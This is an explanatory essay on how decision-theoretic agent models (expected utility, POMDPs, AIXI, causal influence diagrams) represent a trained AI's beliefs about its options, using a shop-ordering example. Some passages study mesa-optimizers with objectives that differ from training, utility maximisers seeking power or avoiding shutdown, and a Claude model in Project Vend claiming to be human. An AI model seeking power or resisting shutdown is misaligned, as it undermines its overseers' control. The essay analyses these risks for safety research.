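# How formal agent models in AI safety represent a learned agent's beliefs about its own situation

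## What an agent model fixes in advance, and what a trained system works out for itself

An agent model is a mathematical description of something that makes choices. Economists and philosophers built the standard version in the mid-twentieth century with people in mind. AI safety researchers now use it to study questions such as whether a system with a certain goal would let its operators switch it off, or how it would behave in a setting its designers never tested. The theorist nearly always starts by specifying the situation, including what the agent can do and what each choice would lead to, and then works out which choice is best. A neural network never receives that description. It forms its own picture of where it is and what it can do, mostly during training, and that picture may be wrong or leave out things the theorist took for granted. Researchers disagree about whether the standard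 model can describe such a system and, if it can't, what should replace it.

### The parts of the model

Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, introduces the standard form with a choice between a year on a boat in the Caribbean and a year at home. A table represents the choice. Each row is an option, something the agent can choose, and the rows together make up the menu. Each column is a state, a condition that the agent does not control but that affects the result; here the boat either is seaworthy or is not. Where a row meets a column there is an outcome. The agent has a probability $p$ for each state and a utility $u$ for each outcome, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

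$$EU(A_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(S_j)\,u(O_{ij})$$

Here $A_i$ is an option, $S_j$ a state, and $O_{ij}$ the outcome of that option in that state. Suppose the boat is seaworthy with probability 1/2. Sailing has utility 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying home has utility 100 either way. The expected utility of sailing is then 110 and that of staying home is 100, so the agent should sail.

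Somebody has to supply the table's rows and columns, because the formula doesn't produce them. Thoma admits that her own table does this badly, since it leaves out whether the money will last the year. The statistician Leonard Savage used the term "grand world" for a decision problem that covers every eventuality the agent might care about. According to Thoma, the philosopher James Joyce holds that real agents always solve a coarser "small world" problem instead, which is reasonable to the extent that they have grounds to think the full problem would give the same answer. A person who uses the theory to make up her mind both draws the table and makes the choice. With a trained system, the theorist draws the table, but the system chooses using whatever it has in place of one.

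Choices that unfold over time need more machinery, and the usual framework is the Markov decision process. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a start state, a reward $r$ for each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. What the agent needs is a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every observation. The best policy has the highest expected value of

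$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_{t+1})$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action at time $t$.

A theorist who is unsure how the environment works will put a probability distribution over the possibilities. Marklund and colleagues also ask whose uncertainty this distribution represents. Many papers treat it as the agent's initial beliefs. Often, though, the designer installs it in the agent, which makes it part of the algorithm, so it makes little sense to score the agent's policy against it. Because Marklund and colleagues want to score policies, they let the distribution express the uncertainty of the designer or of some third party. As a result, their formalism has no symbol for the agent's own beliefs and represents the agent only as a policy.

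Preferences, which utilities measure, can also be understood in two ways. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Decision Theory* contrasts the "revealed preference" account popular among economists, on which preferences merely represent how an agent chooses, with the account most philosophers hold, on which a preference is a judgement that explains the choice. The difference matters a good deal for machines because, as Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, one can construct an objective that is maximised by any given policy. So finding a utility function that fits what a system does is not by itself evidence about what the system wants or believes.

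### A learning agent and a learned agent

Standard models do let agents learn, in a particular sense. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a compact version. The agent cannot see the state of the world $z$, only an observation $x$ that depends on it. Its world-model has two parts: $p$, which fixes how probable each observation is in each state, and $T$, which fixes how its actions change the state. Its belief $q_t$ is a probability distribution over the states at time $t$. At each step the agent first pushes its old belief forward through $T$, to allow for what its last action $a_{t-1}$ did, and then reweights each state by how well that state accounts for the new observation:

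$$\bar q_t(z)=\sum_{z'}T(z\mid z',a_{t-1})\,q_{t-1}(z'),\qquad q_t(z)\propto p(x_t\mid z)\,\bar q_t(z)$$

The agent updates its belief at every step, but its world-model stays fixed. One of Levine's examples is a pizza drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address. Better position readings would make the drone surer of where it is but wouldn't correct the map, so it would still deliver the pizza to the highway. Levine notes that an agent unsure of how the world works can include that uncertainty in the hidden state, so that it also learns the dynamics through the same two steps that update its belief. But it can only choose among the candidate dynamics that someone specified in advance.

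A learned agent, by contrast, is a system whose way of choosing came from training rather than from a programmer. It may or may not keep learning in use. A hand-written program that applies the two steps above is a learning agent but not a learned one. A trained network is a learned agent even after its weights stop changing. Whatever versions of $p$ and $T$ it has also came from training, so there is no written specification of them to look up.

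This requires two models where the textbook has one. The modeller's model is the theorist's description of the environment, the options and the payoffs, and it is called the objective model when the theorist assumes it is true. The subjective model is the agent's own representation of its environment, its options and their effects. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, use both: $\mathcal{M}$ for the real environment and $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ for the AI's internal model. They define a belief as a probabilistic statement that follows from $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$, such as "The AI is 80% confident that this decision will lead to that event", and see no reason in principle to expect such a statement to be true. They treat $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ as a mathematical stand-in that tracks behaviour and make no claim about what the network computes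 inside. Both models have the same variables, including the same decision variable, so an AI of this kind can be wrong about what its options do but not about which options it has.

Some learned agents may choose by explicit search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because the search was done by its designer. Training is an optimiser, since it searches through settings of a network's weights. If it produces a network that also runs a search, that network is a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimizer" in the paper's terms. The paper's main concern is that the network's objective may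 differ from the one that guided training. For example, if every door in the training mazes was red, a network that seeks red things scores as well as one that seeks doors. A search also needs a set of candidates and a way to predict what each would do, and training shapes these as much as it shapes the objective. A learned agent may instead run on a collection of heuristics, in which case it is less clear what it would mean for it to have a list of options.

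### One stock order and three explanations

Suppose a trained agent orders stock for a shop. Demand next week is equally likely to be high or low. A large order earns 100 if demand is high and loses 40 if it is low. A small order earns 20 either way. The agent can also pay 10 to learn the demand from the manager before placing the better order.

| Option | High demand | Low demand | Expected utility |
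|---|---|---|---|
| Large order | 100 | −40 | 30 |
| Small order | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ask, then order | 90 | 10 | 50 |

Asking is the best option in the modeller's model. The agent places the large order. Why?

The agent may dislike asking. The table includes only the shop's cost of 10 for asking. If the agent adds a penalty $d$ for troubling the manager, asking is worth $50-d$ to it, and any $d$ of at least 20 makes the large order a best choice even though the agent's beliefs are correct.

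Or it may believe that asking reveals nothing. It would then expect to pay 10 and place the large order anyway, so asking is worth $30-10=20$ to it. A less extreme belief can also stop it from asking. Suppose the agent thinks that the manager's answer, whether "high" or "low", is right with probability $q$. If $q$ is at least 4/7, the answer is good enough to act on, and asking has an expected utility of $70q-20$. That exceeds 30 only when $q$ is above 5/7. An agent that thinks the manager is right 70% of the time will therefore not ask, even though it considers the answer informative.

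The remaining possibility is that the agent does not represent asking as an option. In that case, it chooses the large order because that is the better of the two options it does represent. It never compares ordering with asking, so its choice does not depend on any opinion about the manager's reliability or any reluctance to ask.

All three explanations fit the order equally well, and a longer record of similar orders under the same conditions would not help tell them apart. Levine makes the general point that many combinations of goal and world-model are consistent with the same behaviour. A version of this problem arises in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tests whether language models' reported beliefs match their behaviour. An agent whose preferences merely vary with the evidence looks the same from outside as one that holds beliefs about what the evidence indicates.

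Changing the conditions does help tell these agents apart. Suppose an operator tells the agent that the manager knows the demand. An agent that dislikes asking still dislikes it, and places the large order as before. An agent that thought asking was useless now values it at 50, and asks. An agent whose options never included asking may believe the operator and still have no way to act on the information. If the operator instead mentions only that the agent may ask, only the agent that lacked that option changes.

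| Why the agent did not ask | It hears that the manager knows the demand | It hears that it may ask the manager |
|---|---|---|
| It dislikes asking | Large order | Large order |
| It believes that asking reveals nothing | Asks | Large order |
| Asking is not among its options | Large order | Asks, if it expects a useful answer |

The bottom right cell is conditional because a new row has no numbers in it at first. The agent has to estimate what asking would achieve, and the expected-utility formula doesn't specify how. In practice, the messages are also harder to separate than the table suggests. "The manager knows the demand" may well prompt the agent to consider asking, and an operator who mentions an option may seem to recommend it. Changing the price of asking is another way to distinguish the agents. If asking became free, an agent with a dislike of asking between 20 and 30 would start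 to ask, whereas one that expects to learn nothing would be indifferent.

Something close to the second message has been tested on software tasks with missing details. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that, without explicit prompting, language models almost never asked the user questions, even when the task was badly underspecified. Prompts that encouraged questions had very different effects across models. Claude Sonnet 4 did best under strong encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked questions more or less arbitrarily under every prompt, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. These models are from 2024 and 2025, but *AM-Bench* (2026) still finds few requests for clarification when a task leaves its constraints unclear. The results don't show that the models that responded to encouragement had previously lacked asking as an option, because the prompts both mentioned that option and signaled that the user would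 welcome questions, which could just as well have overcome a dislike of asking or a doubt about it.

Engineers have also built this calculation directly into assistants. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. In the shop example, the gain would be 30 and the effort 10. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) similarly compares the net value of asking with the value of acting immediately. Both methods could correct an agent that misjudges the value of a question, but the designer decides in advance that the agent will consider asking.

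### Four questions about one's own situation

The shop agent could go wrong in other ways too. Its beliefs about its own situation cover four things: what the world is like, what it can do, what would follow from each action, and on which occasion it is choosing.

The agent's beliefs about what the world is like cover demand and whether the manager has seen the sales figures. The standard model represents these with states and their probabilities. The agent's beliefs about what follows from an action cover whether the manager will pass the figures on, and the model represents these with outcomes or transition probabilities. The two kinds of belief are easy to confuse. For example, an agent might believe that asking reveals nothing because the manager hasn't seen the figures, or because the manager never answers messages. The agent would respond to news about what the manager knows only in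 the first case.

An agent's menu is its answer to the question "What can I do?" An agent can miss an option it has, and it can also represent one it lacks. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of the company's Claude model ran a small shop in its San Francisco office and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. What a language model says is weak evidence of what guides its actions, but a model that acted on this claim would include walking over to the shelves among its options, which it could not do.

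The table does not show which occasion of choice the agent is facing. Suppose the agent receives the same request every time stock runs low and keeps no record of its replies. The current request may be the first of the day, or it may repeat one that the agent answered an hour ago with a large order. The theorist can add a column for each case, but the probability of the second case depends on how the agent tends to answer such requests, which is what it is trying to decide.

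The main views differ over how much of an agent's beliefs about its own situation the standard model can represent. The most conservative view is that it can represent all of them, since a theorist can write an agent's mistakes into its probabilities and utilities or into a larger set of states. Researchers who start from behaviour try to prove that an agent which performs well across enough altered environments must have a largely accurate causal model of them, or at least act as if it did. Some researchers use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect with added nodes for decisions and utilities, and draw one for the agent alongside the modeller's own. Models of imperfect recall describe an agent that forgets what it earlier knew or did, and so may not know which of several choices it now faces. Critics who write about embedded agency think there is a more basic problem,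 which is that the standard model separates an agent from its world. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) takes the misspecified-beliefs view from economics and applies it to AI systems. On this view, an agent can learn and choose rationally and still go wrong, because it gives no probability to the true description of its environment. Theories of unawareness hold that failing to conceive of a possibility is different from thinking it improbable, and needs its own formal treatment. Some decision theorists start from the agent's choices and derive from them the options and states that the agent itself distinguishes.

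## The view that the standard model is enough

Defenders of the standard model can answer the shop example without any new mathematics. The theorist can treat anything the agent is unsure about as another hidden fact about the world. The theorist also doesn't need to know how the agent reaches its choices, as long as the choices fit the formula. AIXI, an existing theoretical agent, already considers every environment a computer could simulate, which seems to leave out very little.

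### Putting the agent's uncertainty into the state

A partially observable Markov decision process is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. Its history of observations and actions keeps growing, but it doesn't need to keep all of it. The belief $q_t$, which the agent updates in the two steps described earlier, contains everything in the history that bears on the future. The theorist can therefore treat the belief itself as the state of a new process, one that the agent observes fully. The best value the agent can achieve from a belief $q$ satisfies

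$$V(q)=\max_{a\in A}\Big[\rho(q,a)+\gamma\sum_{x}P(x\mid q,a)\,V(q^{a,x})\Big]$$

where $\rho(q,a)$ is the immediate reward the agent expects from action $a$, $P(x\mid q,a)$ is the probability it gives to observing $x$ next, and $q^{a,x}$ is the belief it would then hold. Information needs no separate term. An action that earns nothing can still be the best one if it leads to beliefs that the agent can act on more profitably.

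In the shop, let the hidden state have two parts: next week's demand, and whether the manager is informed or guessing. An informed manager is always right and a guessing one is right half the time. If the agent thinks the manager is informed with probability $m$, it expects a correct answer with probability $(1+m)/2$, and asking is worth $35m+15$. The large order is worth 30, so the agent asks only if $m$ is above 3/7. Say it starts at 1/5. Asking is worth 22, and it places the large order. Then the manager happens to post a forecast, which turns out to be right. Demand is drawn afresh each week but the manager stays the same, so the agent's new probability that the manager is informed is

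$$m'=\frac{m}{m+\tfrac12(1-m)}=\frac{2m}{1+m}=\frac13$$

A second correct forecast takes it to 1/2. Asking is now worth 32.5, and the agent asks. An agent that looked beyond the coming week might ask sooner, because an answer would also help it judge whether the manager is worth asking again.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, do the same thing with a graph. If the agent knows how its environment works, its decision needs to depend only on the current state. If it doesn't, they add a node $\Theta^T$ for the unknown transition parameters and a node $\Theta^R$ for the unknown reward parameters. They also draw links from past states and rewards to the decision, since these are now evidence about the parameters. When the agent can't see the state either, they find it simpler to let the hidden state hold the parameters. The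 resulting diagram represents an agent that learns but still "knows", as they put it, the framework it is facing, because its designers built it for that framework or trained it there beforehand. The diagram has no parameter for unknowns about the set of actions.

The theorist can get around that by making the availability of an action a hidden fact too. Suppose the shop agent gives probability $a$ to its message reaching the manager, who knows the demand. The agent pays 10 whether or not the message gets through, so trying to ask is worth $20+30a$. With $a=1/10$ this comes to 23, so the agent places the large order. Learning that the manager knows the demand changes nothing, but learning that it may ask raises $a$ to 1, and the agent then asks. The agent with no asking option behaved the same way in the earlier table, although here the agent could choose to ask from the start.

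The two agents behave differently when the stakes rise. If the payoff of every order is multiplied by ten and a message still costs 10, the large order earns 300 on average and trying to ask earns $290+300a$, which is 320 when $a=1/10$. So the agent that assigns a small probability to reaching the manager will try. An agent that has never thought of asking will keep placing the large order however high the stakes get. Setting $a$ to zero would reproduce that behavior, but then no message could ever get the agent to ask, because Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability from zero.

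A defender of the standard model could reply that Markov decision processes allow different actions in different states, so the theorist could add a state in which the agent has noticed that it can ask the manager. The enlarged process describes the agent's behaviour well from outside, but the theorist can no longer predict the agent's choices by solving it. The best policy would give up as much as 20 in reward for a reminder that the manager exists, because noticing raises the agent's expected reward from 30 to 50. An agent that has never thought of asking has no reason to give up anything for that reminder.

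### Choices without an inner story

A different defence starts from representation theorems, which are proofs that choices obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Levine states the classical one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Take a finite set of outcomes $\Omega$, and call any probability distribution over them a lottery. Suppose the agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and its preferences never run in a circle (transitivity) or reverse abruptly when probabilities change slightly (continuity). Suppose also that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two it prefers (independence). Then there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent weakly prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$ exactly when

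$$\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}L(\omega)\,u(\omega)\;\ge\;\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}M(\omega)\,u(\omega)$$

The proof does not depend on what happens inside the agent. It applies equally to a program that calculates expected utilities and to a bundle of heuristics that makes the same choices. This makes it convenient for modelling learned agents, whose inner workings are mostly obscure. Everitt and colleagues adopt a similar attitude, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On this view, it is enough that treating a system as an agent with a goal predicts what it does. They accept that the goal is "a kind of fiction" for a network whose weights have stopped changing and which receives no reward in use, but the network still acts as if it were pursuing the reward from its training.

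Levine argues that a learned agent can be expected to obey the axioms because competition may eliminate agents with circular preferences. Such an agent will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think this argument proves less than many alignment researchers have assumed. An agent that cannot compare some options can still avoid sure losses if it refuses any offer worse than something it has already turned down. They also cite a result that, for a large class of utility functions, no tractable procedure produces choices that satisfy the axioms.

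The shop raises a problem even for an agent that does satisfy them, because someone has to say which lotteries the agent was choosing between. Asking and then ordering is an even chance of 90 or 10. The large order is an even chance of 100 or −40. The agent places the large order, and a theorist who assumes that both were options must conclude that

$$u(100)-u(90)\;\ge\;u(10)-u(-40)$$

In other words, going from a profit of 90 to 100 matters at least as much to this agent as going from a loss of 40 to a profit of 10. That would be an unusually strong taste for gambling. If asking was never among the agent's options, it may have no such taste, and it could well choose the safer gamble if offered both. The theorist can make the model fit by treating 90 earned after asking and 90 earned without asking as different outcomes with different utilities. This works whatever the agent does, so it is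 no evidence that the agent dislikes asking.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also doesn't derive an agent's beliefs, because it takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given. Leonard Savage's later theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's choices.

### AIXI and its alphabet

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents AIXI as a complete mathematical model of a superintelligent agent. An agent that knew its environment could simply plan. AIXI doesn't know it, so it plans with a weighted mixture of all the environments in a very large class. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the class as covering all computable dynamics and reward functions. With $a$ for actions and $e$ for percepts, each of which combines an observation with a reward, the mixture is

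$$\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the class of environments and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes environment $\nu$, so simpler environments start with more weight. After each percept, environments that gave it a high probability gain weight and the others lose weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the mixture. $\mathcal M$ includes environments with the informed manager, the guessing manager, and managers who behave in other ways.

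According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI's prediction method makes the fewest mistakes on average across all computable environments, and no agent can score higher than AIXI on the associated measure of intelligence. However, neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a finding that an unlucky choice of starting weights can prevent AIXI from ever converging on the best behaviour. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) cautions that Bayesian agents typically do well only if the true environment is in the class of environments they consider. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove that variants of AIXI fail when the agent is itself part of the environment.

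The symbol $a$ represents the agent's options. *On the Computability of AIXI* requires finite sets of actions and percepts, and *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) uses a finite "alphabet" for each. AIXI is uncertain about everything its actions might do, but the theorist has chosen the set of actions in advance.

If the alphabet is keystrokes, it does not restrict which messages the shop agent can consider. Every possible message is a sequence of keystrokes, and AIXI evaluates all of them, including "ask the manager". A language model also has a fixed vocabulary and could produce any string of words, but unlike AIXI it has limited computation. A vocabulary of 1,000 words makes $10^{30}$ ten-word messages, and a real system can compare only a tiny fraction of them. A theorist who knows the system's alphabet therefore still knows almost nothing about which messages it will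 consider sending. Hutter reports that an approximation of AIXI learned to play Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error without being given the rules. This is impressive, but those games have few enough moves at each turn for the agent to try them all.

### Power-seeking on a decision tree

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the standard model to examine the claim, which much of AI safety relies on, that agents with most goals would find power useful and so tend to seek it. He represents a situation as a decision tree, with choice nodes where the agent picks a branch and chance nodes where each branch has a set probability. The tree is finite and ends in outcomes from a finite set of at least three. Each strategy for a tree produces a lottery over outcomes, and $\mathcal L(t)$ is the set of lotteries the agent could get from strategies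 in tree $t$. The agent maximises expected utility, so it values each subtree by the best lottery available there. Its ranking of subtrees therefore does not depend on which alternatives are on offer or what it chose before.

Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no region of utility functions, and give probability zero to indifference among all outcomes. Tarsney also assumes that the agent chooses at random between options it values equally. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, and he defines "wider" in four ways.

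| Kind of power | What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and more | Chooses it more often than not |
| Interiority | The other's lotteries, with room to spare in every direction | Almost surely chooses it |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Chooses it at least half the time |
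| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Chooses it more often than not |

Under interiority, the stronger position offers the weaker position's best lottery and all lotteries close enough to it. One of these shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes prefers it. Tarsney argues that several familiar claims are special cases. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and if it survived it could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, so surviving leaves it at least as powerful. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

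Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all trees by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. For example, with three possible outcomes, one position might let the agent eliminate an outcome of its choice and get an even chance of the other two, while another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. An agent that likes two outcomes equally and hates the third gets an expected utility of 1 from eliminating and 4/5 from raising. An agent that cares about only one outcome gets 1/2 from eliminating and 3/5 from raising. Which position attracts more agents therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney concludes that convergence on power is real but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty.

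Tarsney doesn't distinguish the tree that the theorist draws from the tree that the agent thinks it faces, and his agent chooses from the one it is in. The shop example shows how much this distinction matters. Suppose that asking is free, so that his result applies exactly, and that the possible outcomes are a profit of 100, a profit of 20 and a loss of 40. An agent that orders straight away can have 20 for certain, an even chance of 100 or −40, or a mixture of these. An agent that asks first can have any of those and also an even chance of 100 or 20, by placing the large order only when demand is high. Asking is therefore more powerful by inclusion.

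A random agent benefits from asking only if it ranks 20 between the other two outcomes, since otherwise it will order the same size whatever the manager tells it. Ignoring ties, the probability of that ranking is 1/3. In the other 2/3 of cases, the agent is indifferent and flips a coin, so it asks half the time. Random agents therefore ask with probability $1/3+1/3=2/3$, as we would expect from Tarsney's theorem.

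Now suppose the agent believes that the manager's answer is worthless. Both branches of the agent's own tree then lead to the same lotteries, so the agent is always indifferent and asks with probability 1/2. If its tree has no branch for asking, the agent asks with probability 0, even though the theorist's tree has not changed.

The theorem is true whether it is applied to the theorist's tree or the agent's. Applied to the theorist's tree, it ranks positions by how useful they would be to an agent that understood them. It predicts behaviour only when applied to the agent's tree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attach the same condition to a related result, saying that utility maximisers avoid being shut down provided they are aware of the shutdown button. They add that many present-day algorithms show no preference about when they stop because they cannot represent the environment they exist in.

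A defender can accept all this and say that the theorist should use the agent's tree. Tarsney's proofs would still hold without changes. Very capable agents may also have trees close to the true one, and one theorem suggests that agents which cope with enough altered environments must act on a largely accurate causal model. It is reasonable to hope for this accuracy about actions the agent has practised, but less so about rare, drastic actions such as seizing control of something, which training will mostly not have covered. An agent could also err in the other direction and see a path to near-absolute power that doesn't exist. It would then have as much reason to take that path as an agent that sees a real one.

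Tarsney's outcomes also leave out any dislike of the act itself, such as a reluctance to bother the manager. He mentions this limitation and suggests that an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than an attraction to it, from the perspective of someone who doesn't know the agent's preferences. But developers try to train particular aversions into their systems, so this assumption looks doubtful for agents people actually build.

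### Savage's small worlds

Savage thought his own theory suited "small worlds" and was less useful in large ones, a difference he explained with the proverbs "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it." Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, follows the economist Ken Binmore's reading, in which a world is small if it is always feasible to look before leaping, and large if there are some bridges one cannot cross before coming to them. Naudé argues that AI systems designed around expected utility can work only in small worlds such as search engines and chatbots, and that worries about their alignment may therefore become less urgent.

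The conclusion doesn't follow. If expected utility theory is reliable only in small worlds, it is a poor guide to a system operating in a large one, but that doesn't prevent a system from operating there. Naudé was writing in March 2023 about narrow systems. By May 2026, as Levine notes, AI systems were succeeding about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person roughly sixteen hours. Many unforeseen situations can arise in tasks that long.

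The limit itself is harder to dismiss. A person can at least try to apply Joyce's test for a small world, which is whether the full problem would give the same answer. A trained system's simplifications were good enough for its training environment, but it may have no way of noticing when they no longer are. Naudé describes a simulation in which agents learned how much to save while they had little wealth, then saved the wrong amount when moved to a high-wealth environment. Agents trained while rich did just as badly when moved to a low-wealth environment.

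### A utility function for any behaviour

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the standard model fits too many systems. As Ortega and colleagues pointed out, any policy is optimal for some objective, so even an "agent" that does nothing counts as a maximiser. One such objective assigns utility 1 to every history in which the agent does what it actually does, and 0 to every other history. So saying that a system maximises expected utility does not, without further assumptions, rule out anything it might do.

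Defenders reply by restricting the utility functions. Tarsney does so when he attaches utility only to final outcomes. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, concede that utilities over whole histories can describe any behaviour, and try to measure how far a policy $\pi$ fits simpler goals:

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{drawn from policies that are good for a random reward function})}{P(\pi\mid\text{drawn at random from all policies})}$$

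A score of 1 means that the policy is no more typical of agents with goals than of random behaviour. A stricter version allows only a few states or transitions to carry reward, which excludes contrived goals that reward every step the agent happens to take. Xu and Rivera estimated the score by training classifiers on policies from 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most informative feature was whether a policy took actions that left the agent in the same state, which goal-directed policies tended to avoid. They then fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, using feedback on either a few words of each text or all of them, and a classifier could distinguish the two kinds of model by their internal activations. This falls far short of detecting a goal, because the link between sparse feedback and goals is only an analogy.

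Most policies will not do well on the score, which answers the charge of emptiness. But the score doesn't separate goals from beliefs, because Xu and Rivera compute it in an environment they wrote themselves. Levine's pizza drone, with its mislabelled map, would score well and appear to have the goal of leaving pizzas on the highway.

### Revising the world-model

Levine admits in a footnote that holding the world-model fixed is "somewhat unrealistic", because real agents also revise it. He adds that theorists can include a separate learning process to represent those revisions.

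Defenders of the standard model can again enlarge the hidden state to include every way the world might work, so that revising the model becomes ordinary updating. This is more plausible for a trained network than for a person. Once the weights stop changing, the network can learn only by running those same weights on new input, which could be described as updating within one very large fixed model.

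The theorist would still have to know which possibilities that model contains. The shop agent from the earlier example thinks its manager is either informed or guessing. If the manager actually reads the sales chart upside down and is wrong every time, the manager is as useful as an informed one, since the agent could do the opposite of what the answer suggests. But after one wrong forecast the agent is certain that the manager is guessing, and more wrong forecasts won't change that belief.

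## What an agent's behaviour shows about its model of the world

An agent that wrongly believes its manager is guessing will keep passing up useful answers and do worse than it could. Mistaken beliefs tend to hurt performance, so an agent that does well across enough different situations can't be badly mistaken about how they work. Since 2024 a group of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, has turned this idea into theorems. They start from how well an agent performs, rather than assuming it has a model of its environment, and prove that its choices determine one.

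An older theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, shows only that some best controller of a system is a deterministic function of the system's state. People often cite it as proof of a similar claim, that any good controller must have a model of the system. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem is much weaker than this, because the function could be trivial.

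A thermostat controls a room's temperature well without any real model of the room. Levine imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat then cools the room, and cools it more as the temperature drops. An agent that kept succeeding after every such change would have to keep track of what causes what.

### Diagrams, interventions and regret

Suppose a clinic's patients each carry one of two strains of an infection, strain 0 or strain 1, and strain 1 is more common among patients who have been in hospital. They may have caught it there, or strain 1 may make people ill enough to need a hospital. Past records can't show which explanation is right, because both fit the same correlation. But if people were admitted to hospital at random, strain 1 would become more common among them under the first explanation and not under the second.

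A Bayesian network represents a situation like this as a graph. Its nodes are variables and its arrows never form a loop. Each variable $V_i$ has a table of probabilities that depend only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The probability of any combination of values is a product of table entries:

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

The network is causal if each table describes a separate mechanism, so that someone could change one without changing the others. An intervention is such a change. The simplest intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(V_i=v)$, fixes a variable at one value and so removes its factor from the product.

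A causal influence diagram adds two kinds of node. A decision node $D$ has no table, because the agent's policy supplies its probabilities, and the arrows into it show what the agent observes when it decides. A utility node $U$ gives a number for each combination of its parents' values. If the clinic's agent prescribes one of two drugs without seeing the strain, and hospital stays affect the strain, the diagram is

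$$H\to S\to R\to U\leftarrow D$$

Here $H$ is whether the patient has been in hospital, $S$ is the strain, and $R$ is which of the drugs would cure this patient. $U$ is 1 if the agent prescribes a drug that works and 0 otherwise. The agent's regret is the expected utility it gives up by following its own policy $\pi$ instead of the best one, $\pi^*$:

$$\delta=\mathbb E^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb E^{\pi}[U]$$

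### From low regret to a causal model

Richens and Everitt treat a distributional shift as an intervention on the environment. They use local interventions, which change a variable's value by a rule that ignores every other variable, for example by fixing it or flipping it. Describing such a shift doesn't require knowing which way the arrows in the causal graph run. The agent also faces mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random with set probabilities, and shifts that hide some of what it normally observes. It is told which shift has happened and has to respond without retraining. Being told makes the task easier, so an agent that wasn't told would need all the same knowledge.

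Suppose the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every one of these shifts. The theorem is that, for almost all diagrams that meet two conditions, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the variables that influence the utility. Each probability $P'$ in this model is close to the true one:

$$|P'(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)-P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)|\le\gamma(\delta)$$

The error bound $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when regret is zero and grows linearly with regret when regret is small. The behaviour of an agent with no regret therefore determines both the graph and the probabilities exactly. If the agent has some regret, the recovered graph can omit weak arrows.

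One condition is that the decision must not change anything in the environment that the utility depends on, which holds for labelling an image but not for steering a robot. The other is that no single policy is best for every distribution of the environment's variables, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how widely another one varies but not its average. Shifts in that variable would never change the best choice, so it could not be inferred from the agent's choices.

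Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for any utility that depends on the same variables. Learning to cope with all the shifts is therefore equivalent to learning the model. If it's impossible to tell from the clinic's records whether hospitals spread strain 1, no way of training on those records alone can guarantee an agent that copes with every shift.

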